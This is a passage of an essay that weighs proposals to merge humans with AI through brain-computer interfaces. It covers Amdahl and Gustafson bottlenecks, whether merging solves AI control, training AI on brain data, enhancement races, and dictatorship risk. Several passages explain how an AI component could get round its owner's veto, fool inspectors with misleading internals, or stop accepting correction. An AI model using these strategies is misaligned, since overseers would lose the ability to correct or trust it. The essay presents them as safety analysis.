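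Much of this evidence concerns people who check or approve the machine's work. A supporter of merging can object that this is a foolish way to use a person, and that the human part of a hybrid should decide what is worth doing and leave the steps to the machine.

Another observation from computer engineering supports the objection. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers usually take on bigger jobs instead of running the same job in less time. Suppose a woman spends six minutes of every hour setting aims, and a machine spends the other 54 minutes carrying them out at 100 times human speed. Each hour, the pair does 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 hours of ordinary human work. Amdahl's formula gave 9.2 for what look like the same numbers. The two results are consistent because Amdahl's analyst had to do a tenth of the *work*, while this woman spends a tenth of the *time*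 on a larger job.

So human involvement imposes a low ceiling only when the amount of human work grows with the output, as it did for the software company's reviewers, who had roughly twice as much to read once the developers produced twice as much. The reply succeeds only if the woman can state her aims well enough that the machine rarely has to ask about them, the machine actually pursues those aims (the problem of alignment), something other than her own checking catches its mistakes, and rivals who also let a machine choose the aims gain little by it. The last condition looks doubtful in business, since a firm whose owner deliberates for a week over what to sell could lose to one whose software tries a thousand products in the meantime. It looks safe in a matter like how to spend her own life, because a machine that chose faster would not be choosing what she wants.

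Musk has suggested how a slower part might stay in charge. niplav quotes Tim Urban's 2017 article on Neuralink, which explains that Musk sees AI as a third layer of the mind, on top of the cortex and the older limbic system, which is involved in emotion and drives. A hungry person doesn't say that her limbic system is hungry, and Musk thinks she will likewise come to regard ideas from her AI layer as her own. The cortex does spend much of its effort on getting the body fed, which gives the analogy some support. niplav thinks it fails because an unaligned AI system would be a cleverer agent with different goals from its user's, whereas the layers of the brain don't relate to each other that way. The two layers also evolved in the same skull, and neither can leave and compete on its own.

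Even if every condition holds, the reply is a stronger argument for human direction of AI than for merging. Conveying a choice takes very few bits, as the discussion of bandwidth showed, so someone who only sets the aims could do it by talking. An advocate of implants would have to explain what the surgery adds.

### Letting the human part grow

The other major reply, against premise 1, is that the human part stays fixed only if the added components are foreign to it. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) discusses an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works on the same principles as the cortex. The paper is mainly about joining several brains together, but the device would matter for a single person too. She would have more of the kind of tissue she already thinks with, instead of handing problems to a separate system and waiting for the answer. Sotala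 and Yampolskiy give this as their own answer to de Garis. They suggest that someone who extended her intelligence in this way might stay roughly human-like and keep her values, whereas programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain worked.

In terms of the table, an exocortex would let the analyst's speed keep rising as engineers built larger and faster extensions, rather than doubling it once. By de Garis's proportions, her original neurons would still end up as a tiny fraction of the whole, but the rest would no longer be a separate machine that she was slowing down. The proportions don't settle whether the rest would be *her*, which is a question about identity.

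The proposal assumes a great deal. Scientists would have to understand the cortex's working principles well enough to build with them. Those principles would have to be much the same throughout the cortex for a general-purpose extension to take on many kinds of thinking. The brain would have to adopt the new tissue and route its thoughts through it, over many more connections than any present implant has. The regions beneath the cortex, which an exocortex might not be able to replace, must not become the next bottleneck. If they did, Amdahl's law would apply to them instead, and the person would have to replace them too, which leads to Chalmers's conclusion that the biological core must be replaced.

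A further assumption, perhaps the hardest to defend, is that a design that copies the cortex will remain competitive with designs that don't. The cortex evolved under limits on energy, skull size and the speed of nerve fibres, which an engineer starting from scratch can ignore. If brain-like components were a tenth as efficient as the alternatives, owners of an exocortex would be under constant pressure to switch. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a bleak version of this from Bostrom, in which people who hand over more and more of their skills to non-conscious modules outcompete those who refuse. An exocortex could keep its owner competitive only if thinking in a human way is close to the best way to think, or if something other than competition stops people from changing to a better one.

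## Whether merging would make AI safer

A hybrid that always performs worse than a pure AI system might still be worth building if it were safer. Elon Musk claimed in a 2016 interview that it would be. He said that if everyone who wanted an implant could have one, nobody would need to fear an evil dictator AI "because we are the AI collectively", and that this would solve the control problem of keeping powerful AI systems from acting against people. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (Robbo, 2021) quotes the interview and distinguishes three ways BCIs might make AI safer, taken from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

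1. Merging. People join themselves to AI systems, and the joined system has human values. The device would have to read from the brain and write to it. It would also have to make the goals of the artificial part depend on the person's goals, and nobody has explained how a device could do that.
2. Aid to alignment. Recordings from people's brains teach AI systems what people value. The device would only have to read, and Robbo thinks existing equipment that needs no surgery might be enough.
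3. Enhancement. Implants make researchers cleverer, and the researchers solve the alignment problem. The device would have to read and write well enough to improve someone's thinking, but it wouldn't have to connect her to an AI system at all.

Of the three approaches, only merging is supposed to replace alignment. The other two are ways to achieve it, so progress with either is no evidence that an AI system that is part of us can't turn against us.

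### An AI that is part of us

Strad, a recent graduate, suggests in an Effective Altruism Forum post about the merge that if an AI system were part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more strongly than if engineers had just programmed them in. Strad admits that this is an intuition.

In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy argues for merging by ruling out the alternatives. He considers letting the machines take over, caging them, slowing AI down and adding safety measures to a finished system, and finds a fatal problem with each. He asks whether anyone could align something 1,000 times smarter than people, and suggests starting with something only as smart as a person. He proposes giving human minds hardware that can grow as fast as a machine's. A silicon "co-brain" would offer a person at least 100 times the storage and computing power of her own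 brain. The narrow connection between the two would limit it at first. As the connection widened, the silicon would do more and more of her thinking, until she ran on silicon alone, though McConaghy says "it's all still you!" throughout the change.

The argument seems to need three premises.

1. A person and an AI system that are joined closely enough form a single agent.
2. That agent's aims are the person's aims.
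3. An agent doesn't turn against itself.

A tumour is part of a person and grows from her own cells, yet it can kill her, which is a problem for premise 3. Being part of someone guarantees safety only when the part works for the good of the whole, and premise 2 just assumes that it does.

McConaghy supports premise 2 with the examples of a bicycle and a keyboard, which he says become part of the people who use them. Neither has a goal of its own. An artificial memory, or a device that let someone keep more items in mind at once, might be just as harmless. But a component that plans better than its owner needs a goal to plan towards, and its design and training determine that goal. Its plans can feel like the owner's own ideas and still lead to outcomes she wouldn't want.

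Critics say that merging presupposes the safety it is meant to provide. If the AI system already pursues what the person intends, it was safe before the operation, and as niplav remarks, using a brain-computer interface to align an already aligned system is trivial. Otherwise, the operation connects the person's brain to a capable system with other goals.

### Ways of joining a person to a machine

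A supporter could answer that connecting humans to an AI might itself align the AI. Judging this requires knowing what would pass through the connection, and niplav considers several possibilities.

The person with the implant could supply the AI system's values. The system would show her possible outcomes, the implant would register how desirable she found each one, and the system would look for ways to bring about those she rated highest. But she would be rating descriptions, so an outcome that sounded wonderful and turned out badly would score as well as a good one. Reading her values directly would avoid this problem if the brain stored them in one place, but it may not, and they may be hard to separate from her habits and short-term plans.

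A person with an implant could instead do part of an AI system's thinking. Engineers would identify the part most likely to go wrong, perhaps long-term planning, and assign it to the person, leaving the short-term steps to the machine. This would be an effective safeguard if the machine could do nothing important without a long-term plan. But the system would have to wait for the person, which would make it less competitive.

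A person merged with an AI system could have the power to veto and overwrite whatever the system was about to do. In a related proposal, she would follow the system's reasoning as it happens and look for signs of trouble, such as messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

A person with a keyboard can already rate outcomes, make plans, veto actions and inspect reasoning. An implant might let her do these things faster, but only by a fixed amount, which improvements in AI would cancel out. niplav therefore regards most proposals for merging as proposals for faster interaction. If no way of interacting with an AI system makes it safe, interacting faster won't help much.

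Another weakness of the veto is that it gives an AI component with its own goal a reason to get round its owner. Suppose the component would succeed 90 per cent of the time if left alone, but its owner would stop it half the time. Its chance of success is then 45 per cent, so any plan that gets round her and works more often than that serves its goal better. It could do this without force, by offering her only options that suit it or by becoming so useful that she stops checking. Researchers call this a convergent instrumental strategy, because systems with very different goals would all have reason to adopt it.

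The calculation assumes that the component is a maximiser, a system that looks for the action that best achieves its goal. A system that did a narrow task and then stopped would have much less reason to circumvent people. niplav accepts this and concludes that merging helps only if the AI system is already aligned or isn't a maximiser. In either case, the safety would come from the component's design rather than from its being inside someone's head. Nobody has yet worked out precisely how to specify a capable system that isn't a maximiser.

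### Growing together, and cyborg values

The exocortex offers a better answer to the objection that the argument is circular. A trained AI system brings whatever goals its training gave it, but an extension built like the cortex might start almost empty and learn alongside the person, so that its aims developed from hers. Merging would then not require a component that was already safe.

However, it is a proposal for aligning a machine, so it needs the same testing as any other. An engineer would have to show that the extension kept serving its owner after it had grown far beyond her original brain. A failure would also be harder to undo than one in a data centre, because by then she would be thinking with the faulty part. The proposal also does not justify linking people to the AI systems that companies now build, which finish most of their training before users interact with them.

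The two parts could come to agree because the machine adopts the person's goals, or because the person adopts goals that suit the machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion from Kevin Warwick, the cybernetics professor with the implanted electrodes, that even small differences between a brain and the machinery joined to it could lead people to adopt "cyborg values" that differ from ordinary human ones.

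People's values depend on their circumstances. A woman who could restore her memories from a backup might take risks that seem reckless now. If she could exchange thoughts instantly with other hybrids, she might feel closer to them than to her unenhanced sister. Selection could also change which values are common. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that if human minds ran on computers, employers would copy the workers who didn't mind being copied, and didn't mind being deleted as long as another copy survived. After many rounds of copying, most of these minds would hold those attitudes, even if nobody had changed their opinion.

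These changes would not necessarily be bad. One generation's values often dismay the one before, and few people today would want to keep the values of 1800. But the changes matter to Musk's claim that AI would be safe for humanity because humans would be part of it. If the hybrids' values drift, the hybrids could become indifferent to everyone else even if their artificial parts still did exactly what they wanted.

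A merged system that kept human values exactly as they are could still be dangerous, because humans can be. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how neuroscience could help with AI risk, points out that people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, and that exceptional intelligence has never guaranteed good behaviour. Two hostile governments whose officials merged with AI would still be hostile. Human values are much better than arbitrary ones, so merging could still help, but it falls well short of solving the control problem.

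### Devices that write to the brain

Full merging requires a device that writes to the brain, and whoever controls that device, whether a doctor, an AI system or an intruder, could use it to influence the person directly. niplav argues that people have some defences against manipulation through speech and text, because humans have tried to deceive one another for as long as they have talked. They have had no comparable practice with signals sent straight into the brain. Brain regions are also connected, so a device limited to one region may still affect others.

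Existing devices show that sending signals into the brain can be done responsibly. Responsive neurostimulators for epilepsy, for example, deliver pulses according to settings that doctors choose. A simple device with one job is much easier to check than one whose output depends on a general AI system. Engineers could limit how much information an implant sends to the brain and how many functions it has, but this would also remove much of what merging was supposed to offer. An implant that could place a complete new idea in someone's mind could also place a misleading one there.

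A read-only implant avoids this danger, although an AI system could still learn about human psychology from it. niplav adds that people who inspect an AI system are exposed to some influence even without an implant. A sufficiently capable system might arrange its internal workings so that the inspectors' tools showed them something false, such as signs that it was suffering and ought to be released. A read-only implant therefore doesn't add a new route for persuasion, but it doesn't protect its user from the existing ones.

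### An aid to dictators

The controller could also be a government. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictatorships are vulnerable to people who hide their disloyalty until they can act on it. Implants that read attitudes would expose these people, and implants that alter brain activity could punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred, or instill affection for the ruler so that the thoughts never formed. Such a regime might never fall if it also had nuclear weapons to deter invasion.

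Rafferty's most interesting point is that if implants made it impossible to escape a dictatorship, the countries that are still free would eventually become dictatorships too. Suppose that in any century a free country has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship and a dictatorship has a 60 per cent chance of becoming free. In the long run, 75 per cent of countries would be free at any time (0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6)). Now suppose that implants reduce the chance of escape to zero and change nothing else. After ten centuries, only about 11 per cent of the countries that started free would still be free (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), and the share would keep falling towards zero. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for any chance of collapse that stays above a fixed minimum, provided that escape is impossible.

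The argument depends mostly on that proviso. If dictatorships kept a 2 per cent chance of ending in each century, about 9 per cent of countries would be free in the long run. That would be dreadful, but no country would be stuck under dictatorship permanently. Present technology is nowhere near making dictatorship inescapable. Rafferty writes of detecting dissent without fail, whereas today's speech implants decode words that a cooperative user is trying to say, after he has helped to train the software.

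Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes across a whole population. In a country of 100 million people where one in 1,000 is a dissident, a test that is right 99 per cent of the time would catch 99,000 dissidents and accuse 999,000 loyal citizens. A cruel enough government might accept that. It might not need the test to work, because citizens who believed the state could read their thoughts would censor themselves.

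The countermeasures look weak. Rafferty considers banning non-medical implants, building a stigma against them as treaties have done for landmines, and encouraging read-only devices that need no surgery. But he doubts that laws would survive a crisis or that better read-only devices would reduce demand for devices that also write to the brain. He also suggests that cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses could free people by disabling their implants, but such attacks would also endanger patients whose health depended on theirs.

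This matters to Musk's plan because he wants implants to be widespread. If only a few people merge, they may become the dictators he worries about, but if nearly everyone does, nearly everyone will carry the equipment that Rafferty's argument depends on. Good law and secure devices might prevent its misuse, but those safeguards would then be protecting people from a risk that the implants had added.

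### Teaching AI with brain data

Using brain recordings to train AI systems avoids most of these dangers, since volunteers can wear a scanner for just an afternoon. Thorsten Zander, a professor who co-founded a company in this field, discusses the idea in a podcast episode, *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*. According to its description, AI systems with access to brain signals could get much better at understanding what people truly value.

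Companies now train AI systems on what people write and which answers they prefer. This data shows the results of human judgement but little of how people reach them, so a system can learn to give the approved answer for the wrong reason, like a pupil who has noticed that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct. Mineault and colleagues suggest also training systems to match the brain activity that leads to an answer, which they call brain-informed process supervision. They think it might be most useful where people can't easily explain their reasoning, as in moral judgement or deciding whom to trust.

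Robbo, drawing mainly on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, suggests some uses for brain data. A model could learn to imitate a person's sentences and some of the brain activity behind them. A person judging an AI system's answers could supply a detailed reaction instead of a yes or no. Brain data could also rule out some of the many sets of values that would explain the same behaviour. In each case researchers would first have to learn which signals go with which feelings, and it isn't clear that the result would be better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10.

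Mineault and colleagues see two ways in which brain data could be more useful than simply asking people. It could reveal something that behaviour doesn't, or it could supply more information for the money. They compared reported rates for many devices with a benchmark of 10 bits per second for ordinary behaviour. Electrodes inside the skull reached about 13 in one speech study and a brain scanner using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) reached about 7, while ordinary spelling with electrodes on the scalp reached only 1.3. Electrodes inside the skull require surgery, and fMRI needs an expensive machine, its own room and technicians. Improving a large model would probably take tens or hundreds of hours of recording from each volunteer. The rates are also for recovering words, pictures or movements, and nobody knows how fast a scanner could recover information about what someone values.

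### What the experiments have found

Mineault and colleagues found no clear demonstration that training on brain data had improved an AI system in a way directly relevant to safety. The most relevant experiment they cite trained language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. The training had no measurable effect, possibly because there was too little data.

Results for language are better. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes training speech models on the combined fMRI recordings of several people. The models became up to 50 per cent better at predicting brain activity and also improved on tasks that involve meaning. With this method, measuring how well a model matched a new participant's brain took only a fifth as much scanning, which would lower one of the main costs.

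Merlin and Toneva (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They trained three small language models to keep predicting the words of a text well while carrying as little information as possible about the brain activity of people reading it. The brain images came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from a radio programme. For comparison, they trained copies of the models the same way but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the words.

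On more than 200 tests of language ability, the models trained to match brain activity less closely did worse overall than the comparison models. The effect was clear for two of the three models. For the third, GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other, where the training had reduced the match less. When Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity better, they improved, especially in grammar and meaning.

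These experiments provide very little evidence about safety, which the term "brain alignment" can obscure. Here it means that a model's internal activity can predict a person's brain activity. A system could match the brain closely in this sense and still pursue goals that nobody intended. The recordings also came from brain regions that process language, so removing whatever predicted them probably removed information about language, which would explain the result. Similar work on regions involved in moral judgement or empathy would be more relevant, but the one attempt to study moral decisions found nothing.

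Research on robots comes closer to using the brain to judge a machine's behavior. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is attractive because it is involuntary, so a person can give feedback without stopping to press a button. Earlier systems mostly treated the response as a simple yes or no, and many needed calibrating for each user.

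*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used software to estimate the probability that a human observer would see a robot's current action as a mistake. The researchers turned this estimate into a reward and added it, at different weights, to the ordinary reward for completing the task. The robot succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without the brain signal, 37 per cent with a weight of 0.3, and 14 per cent with a weight of 0.5. The results varied so much between runs that some of this may be chance. But one would expect a useful but imperfect signal to help at a low weight and do harm when the system relies on it too heavily.

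Another limit of an error signal is that it appears only when the observer notices the error, which matters more as AI improves. Someone watching a robot drop a cup will react at once, but someone reading a subtly flawed design for a power station may be entirely satisfied with it, in which case her brain will produce no error signal.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

Some people object to the whole approach. In a 2023 reply to *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav rejected the assumption that alignment is difficult because AI systems would struggle to understand human values. On this view, the hard part is aiming an AI system at any chosen goal. A successful con man understands his victims' hopes very well, and more data about them would make him more dangerous.

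Supporters can reply that brain data used as a reward, as in the robot experiment, helps determine what a system learns to pursue as well as what it knows. A more faithful signal might therefore improve the system's goals too. I think this reply works for systems that people can still judge, though it doesn't settle whether a system trained this way pursues the good outcome or only the signal.

More data could even remove a safeguard. One commenter on Robbo's post pointed out that some proposed AI systems accept correction because they are uncertain what a person wants. Once such a system can accurately predict what the person wants, it no longer has a reason to accept correction. Designers would need a method that becomes safer as the data improves, and brain recordings don't provide one.

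### Cleverer researchers

The case for enhancing researchers is more modest. Researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they would be better at it. This doesn't require anyone to merge with an AI system, or AI systems to read anyone's mind. niplav imagines implants that let researchers look up facts mid-conversation, hold about 11 items in working memory instead of about seven, or send a colleague a complicated mental model without having to explain it. Someone checking whether a training method is safe might then be able to keep track of how nine assumptions depend on one another. No implant does any of this yet, but the argument isn't circular.

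The main objection is that people who build more powerful AI could use the same implants. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that better problem-solving also makes dangerous technologies easier to develop. niplav expects the benefits and harms to cancel out if implants raise only intelligence.

The speedups to alignment and to AI development might not cancel exactly. Suppose alignment needs ten years of research and then five years for companies and governments to adopt the results, while dangerous AI is 16 years away. Alignment is then ready a year before dangerous AI arrives. If implants double the speed of all research but not of adoption, alignment takes ten years. If dangerous AI depends entirely on research, it now arrives in eight years, two years before alignment is ready. But if ten of its 16 years are spent building chips and data centres, which implants don't speed up, it arrives in 13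 years, three years after alignment is ready. So enhancing everyone helps if alignment depends more on human thought than AI development does, and hurts if it depends less.

Enhancement would also favour safety if it made people wiser. niplav observes that many of the people building potentially dangerous AI are already very intelligent, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't stop people from taking such risks. They may lack some separate quality of reflection, or they may never have examined the arguments closely, in which case quicker minds might help. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention proposals to combine cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, which would use technology to give people better motives. Somebody would have to decide which motives are better, and a small group of vastly enhanced people might become "drunk with power", as niplav puts it, before anyone had decided.

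The remaining option is to control who gets the implants. A company with a long lead could supply them only to organisations working on alignment, and niplav thinks they might then be a decisive help. Merge Labs seems unlikely to do this, since OpenAI is among its investors and it hopes eventually to serve healthy people. A seller would also struggle to tell safety researchers from those making AI more capable, because the same person may do both. The company would therefore probably have to refuse almost everybody to keep the implants from people who build dangerous AI.

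## Competition, fairness and consent

If a company can't keep implants from people who build dangerous AI, it can't keep them from anyone's rivals at work either. If an implant makes healthy people better at their jobs and anyone may buy one, each person's decision depends on what the others do, and a choice that is sensible for each of them may leave them all worse off.

### The enhancement game

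Anna and Ben are equally good lawyers who compete for the same clients. Getting an implant means a loss of 3 units, counting the price, the risk of surgery and the weeks of recovery. If only one of them has it, that person takes clients worth 5 units from the other. If both have it, no clients switch lawyers. The table gives Anna's result first, then Ben's.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben gets the implant |
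|---|---|---|
| Anna stays as she is | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| Anna gets the implant | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Anna does better with the implant whether Ben stays as he is (2 instead of 0) or gets one too (−3 instead of −5). The same is true for Ben, so both get the implant and end up 3 units worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever the advantage over an unenhanced rival is greater than the cost and the implant does nothing else.

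Now suppose that each implant also gives its owner 2 units that have nothing to do with rivalry, perhaps because she can remember every novel she has read. It also gives the other lawyer 2 units, because well-drafted contracts save everyone trouble.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stays as she is | 0, 0 | −3, 4 |
| Anna gets the implant | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

Both still have the operation, but this time they are glad that both did. Enhancing everyone leaves each person better off only if the benefit they receive when everyone is enhanced (4 units here) exceeds the cost (3). The competitive advantage cancels out and affects only how strongly people feel pushed. Sales figures therefore can't show whether an implant is doing any good, because the clinics would be equally full in both cases.

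People can also enhance too little, because some of the benefit goes to others. If two lawyers could each buy an implant for 3 units, and each implant gave its owner 1 unit and the other lawyer 5 without moving any clients between them, neither would buy one. Yet if both did, each would be 3 units better off. A government would then have a good reason to subsidise implants.

Competition from AI changes the top left corner of the table. If lawyers without implants would lose their clients to machines, Anna and Ben might each lose 6 units by staying as they are, and −3 would look attractive by comparison. This is roughly the argument for enhancement as a way to stay competitive, but it holds only while implants keep clients from switching to machines. If AI systems improve until even enhanced lawyers lose their clients, Anna and Ben will each have lost 6 units and paid for the surgery as well.

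### Is intelligence only good for winning?

Some critics think cognitive enhancement is mostly a contest for position. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asked what would become of the status of Oxford and Cambridge if everyone could go there. They also quote Kean Birch, who argued that if all parents chose more intelligent children, nobody would gain an advantage over anyone else and the benefit would disappear.

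The two philosophers suspected that such judgements are partly due to status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cited a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with more reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it.

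Their reversal test is meant to expose this bias. They ask anyone who believes that raising a quantity would be bad overall whether lowering it would be bad too. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. That could be true, but it isn't true of most possible levels of most quantities, so the claim needs an explanation. The size of the human heart is easy to explain, since natural selection would have favored hearts matched to the size of the body. There may be a good explanation for average height as well, because making everybody four inches taller would mean new doors, cars and clothes for no obvious gain.

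A second version of the test addresses people who accept all this but worry about the upheaval. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and everyone takes it. Years later the poison begins to fade, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. If it would be absurd to top up the poison to prevent this, it is hard to see what would be wrong with taking the therapy if there had been no poison.

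This is a good argument against Holm and Birch. If intelligence were useful only for beating other people, a poison that took ten IQ points from everyone would do no harm. Almost nobody believes that, because people also use intelligence to cure diseases, avoid disasters and enjoy things. So the lawyers' game must have some benefits unrelated to rivalry.

The reversal test doesn't show that the benefits of enhancement outweigh its drawbacks. Bostrom and Ord assume a safe and affordable method, which brain surgery is not. They also concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, since a wide range of levels of cognitive ability is more likely than a narrow one to include the best level. The test therefore gives its clearest support to enhancements too small to keep pace with AI. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*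 (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for opponents to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suggested. In another reply, *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008), whose subtitle refers to "economistic ethics", Birch contrasts the test with a concern that new technologies will not solve problems of inequality and social justice.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the fullest account of enhancement's public value in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He pointed out that people now take enhancements such as literacy, numeracy and computers for granted, and that many enhancements become more valuable as they spread. Literacy, for example, would be nearly useless to the only person who had it. A more productive workforce also benefits people who are not enhanced, so he expected governments to promote some enhancements, much as they promote schooling.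 He thought they should also worry about how quickly the benefits reached the poor.

Buchanan's argument is persuasive if people make the discoveries. If AI systems made nearly all of them, a cleverer chemist would add little to anyone else's health, and much of the public benefit of enhancement would disappear. People could still compete for the remaining jobs or for rank among humans. Very capable AI might therefore make a useful enhancement wasteful at the time when people felt the most pressure to have it.

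### Agar's limit

According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar earlier defended parents' use of reproductive technology to enhance their children, provided that it enriched the children's life plans and didn't constrain them. He now supports moderate enhancement, which raises important abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise them far beyond those levels.

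Agar gives his main reason in *Humanity's End* (2010), where he argues that the value of many experiences depends on the species of whoever has them. For example, a woman who loves playing string quartets with three friends may get much of her pleasure from struggling with difficult music alongside people of roughly similar ability. If an operation let her hear every flaw in a performance a thousand times as finely as her friends, she would probably lose that pleasure. She might come to enjoy other things, but she has no reason to care about those yet when deciding whether to have the operation. Agar's case for moderation in *Truly Human Enhancement* rests partly on this kind of transformative change.

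One objection to this argument is that children also lose pleasures as they grow up, yet nobody concludes that they should remain children. Bostrom and Ord make this comparison and suggest that it might be good for adults to keep growing intellectually, even if they eventually become rather different people. Agar can answer that a child grows into a world full of adults who share her new interests, while the first radically enhanced people would have few such peers. That answer weakens as more people are enhanced. It is also unclear what counts as "far beyond" human limits, or why the limits of one species should set the threshold.

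Agar's view would severely limit anyone hoping to keep pace with AI through enhancement. He could accept a rise of 25 or even 50 IQ points, which would still leave most people within the existing human range. Benson-Tilsen's researchers, seven standard deviations above the mean, would be well outside it. If only enhancement on that scale can produce people capable of aligning a superintelligence, keeping to Agar's limit means relying on something other than enhancement. Presumably Agar would prefer that, but someone who thinks losing to the machines would be fatal would not.

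### Enhanced and unenhanced people

Agar also worries that radically enhancing only some people could lead to a tyranny of posthumans over humans. Wealthy people would probably get the first implants, earn more with them and buy better ones. Even with equal access, some people would benefit less. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) notes that people differ in how well a device can read their brain activity, and training may not remove the difference.

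Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to fairness. If it would be bad for the rich to become cleverer, would it be good for them to suffer slight brain damage? Very few people would say yes. Nobody thinks it was wrong to teach anyone to read before everyone could learn. But Bostrom and Ord admit that the test can miss a good reason to prefer the status quo. For someone at the average level of welfare, a change in either direction increases inequality, so the status quo is better for equality than a small change either way.

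They suggest allowing enhancements and using public health care to make them cheap. This would be fair, but whether it is wise depends on which of the lawyers' tables is correct. Public provision would spread any real benefits of implants, but if implants only move clients from one lawyer to another, the government would be paying for everyone to risk surgery and end up where they started.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) doubts that a gifted minority would seize power. Short people could in principle band together to kill all the tall ones, he says, but they don't, partly because they would wonder who was next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting uploads (emulated minds) live, trade and lend among ordinary people, and warns against banishing them or treating them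 as property.

That advice makes sense for hybrids too, but tall people and short people need each other's work. An enhanced class with capable machines might need nothing from anyone else. It would then have little reason to consult other people, though it would have no reason to attack them either.

### Whoever owns the component

Elon Musk sees merging as protection against this kind of concentrated power. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that symbiosis with AI would achieve "a sort of democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it.

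An implant could give people access to powerful AI without giving them control over it. Someone with an implant would probably rent most of her artificial intelligence from a company that runs it in a data centre, and that company could change it, raise its price or switch it off. Smartphones gave billions of people a computer, but a few companies have enormous influence over how people use them. Wider access could still help if powerful AI would otherwise exist only in the laboratories of a few organisations.

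Suppose Anna's implant works with only one supplier's AI service, and moving to another would cost her $60,000 in surgery, retraining and lost work. The supplier can then charge her almost $60,000 more than its competitors over the life of the device before she has a reason to leave. Giving up AI services entirely will be even harder if she has lost the habit of working without them, as the Polish endoscopists may have. Makers of medical implants have already left patients with devices that nobody supports.

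Erler and Müller point out that a company could deliberately design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. Someone reading the advice on a screen can ask who is paying for it. If the same advice came through an implant and felt like her own hunch, she might not think to ask, although she would notice if the company raised its price.

They propose certification, modelled on the tests that human financial advisers take, and a requirement that a device explain every recommendation. For implants, a legislature could go further and require makers to let competing services connect, keep older versions running and supply repairs for a fixed number of years. It could also give owners the right to refuse an update, though refusing one might leave a known security hole in a device connected to the owner's brain. These measures would do more to spread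 power than the implants would. Musk's argument depends on them, but they would be just as useful to people who use AI on a laptop.

### Consent under pressure

Many supporters think that people have a right to enhance themselves. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg calls it morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body. It follows from the freedom adults already have to have cosmetic surgery or take up dangerous sports. Sandberg includes the right not to be modified, and lawyers who write about cognitive liberty likewise use the term to mean freedom from unwanted interference with one's brain.

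In the lawyers' game, these two halves of the right conflict. Nobody forces Anna to have the operation, but once Ben has had it, refusing costs her 5 units. People face this kind of pressure all the time. A lawyer who refused to use email would also lose clients, and most people would say that one who adopted it for that reason had chosen freely enough. A brain operation is different because of what it puts at risk and because it is much harder to reverse than opening an email account.

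The pressure to use enhancements is clearer when it comes as a direct order. Erler and Müller expect soldiers to face the strongest pressure, because they have to obey their superiors. In civilian work, they think implants are unlikely to become compulsory soon, and they are more concerned about headsets that measure attention from outside the skull. The American company BrainCo has already supplied such headsets to some Chinese schools, which caused controversy. An employer who made them compulsory would not be violating anyone's body, and Erler and Müller suggest that the order might be no worse in itself than compulsory training. They think it is better to object that workers would feel constantly watched and that people may have a right to let their minds wander. The readings can also mislead, because a worker may be concentrating hard on her phone, and another may do excellent work while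 half distracted.

In Kitamura's model, a person can consent only to what her own brain has processed. If this is right, her capacity to consent has a fixed limit however good machines become, because she must still take in any summary a machine gives her of a decision.

The ceiling may matter less than the model implies. Patients consent to operations without understanding most of the biology. They need to know the main risks and alternatives, have an adviser on their side, and be able to say no. A hybrid could meet the same standard if the summary were honest. That depends on the supplier, and if only the supplier's own machine can check the summary, the hybrid has lost the independent adviser that ordinary patients rely on.

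### Selection for minds that hand themselves over

The discussion so far has considered a single decision by each person. Over many rounds, competition can also change which kinds of people are common, as it would if employers copied the most willing emulated workers. Hanson works out how that would affect wages.

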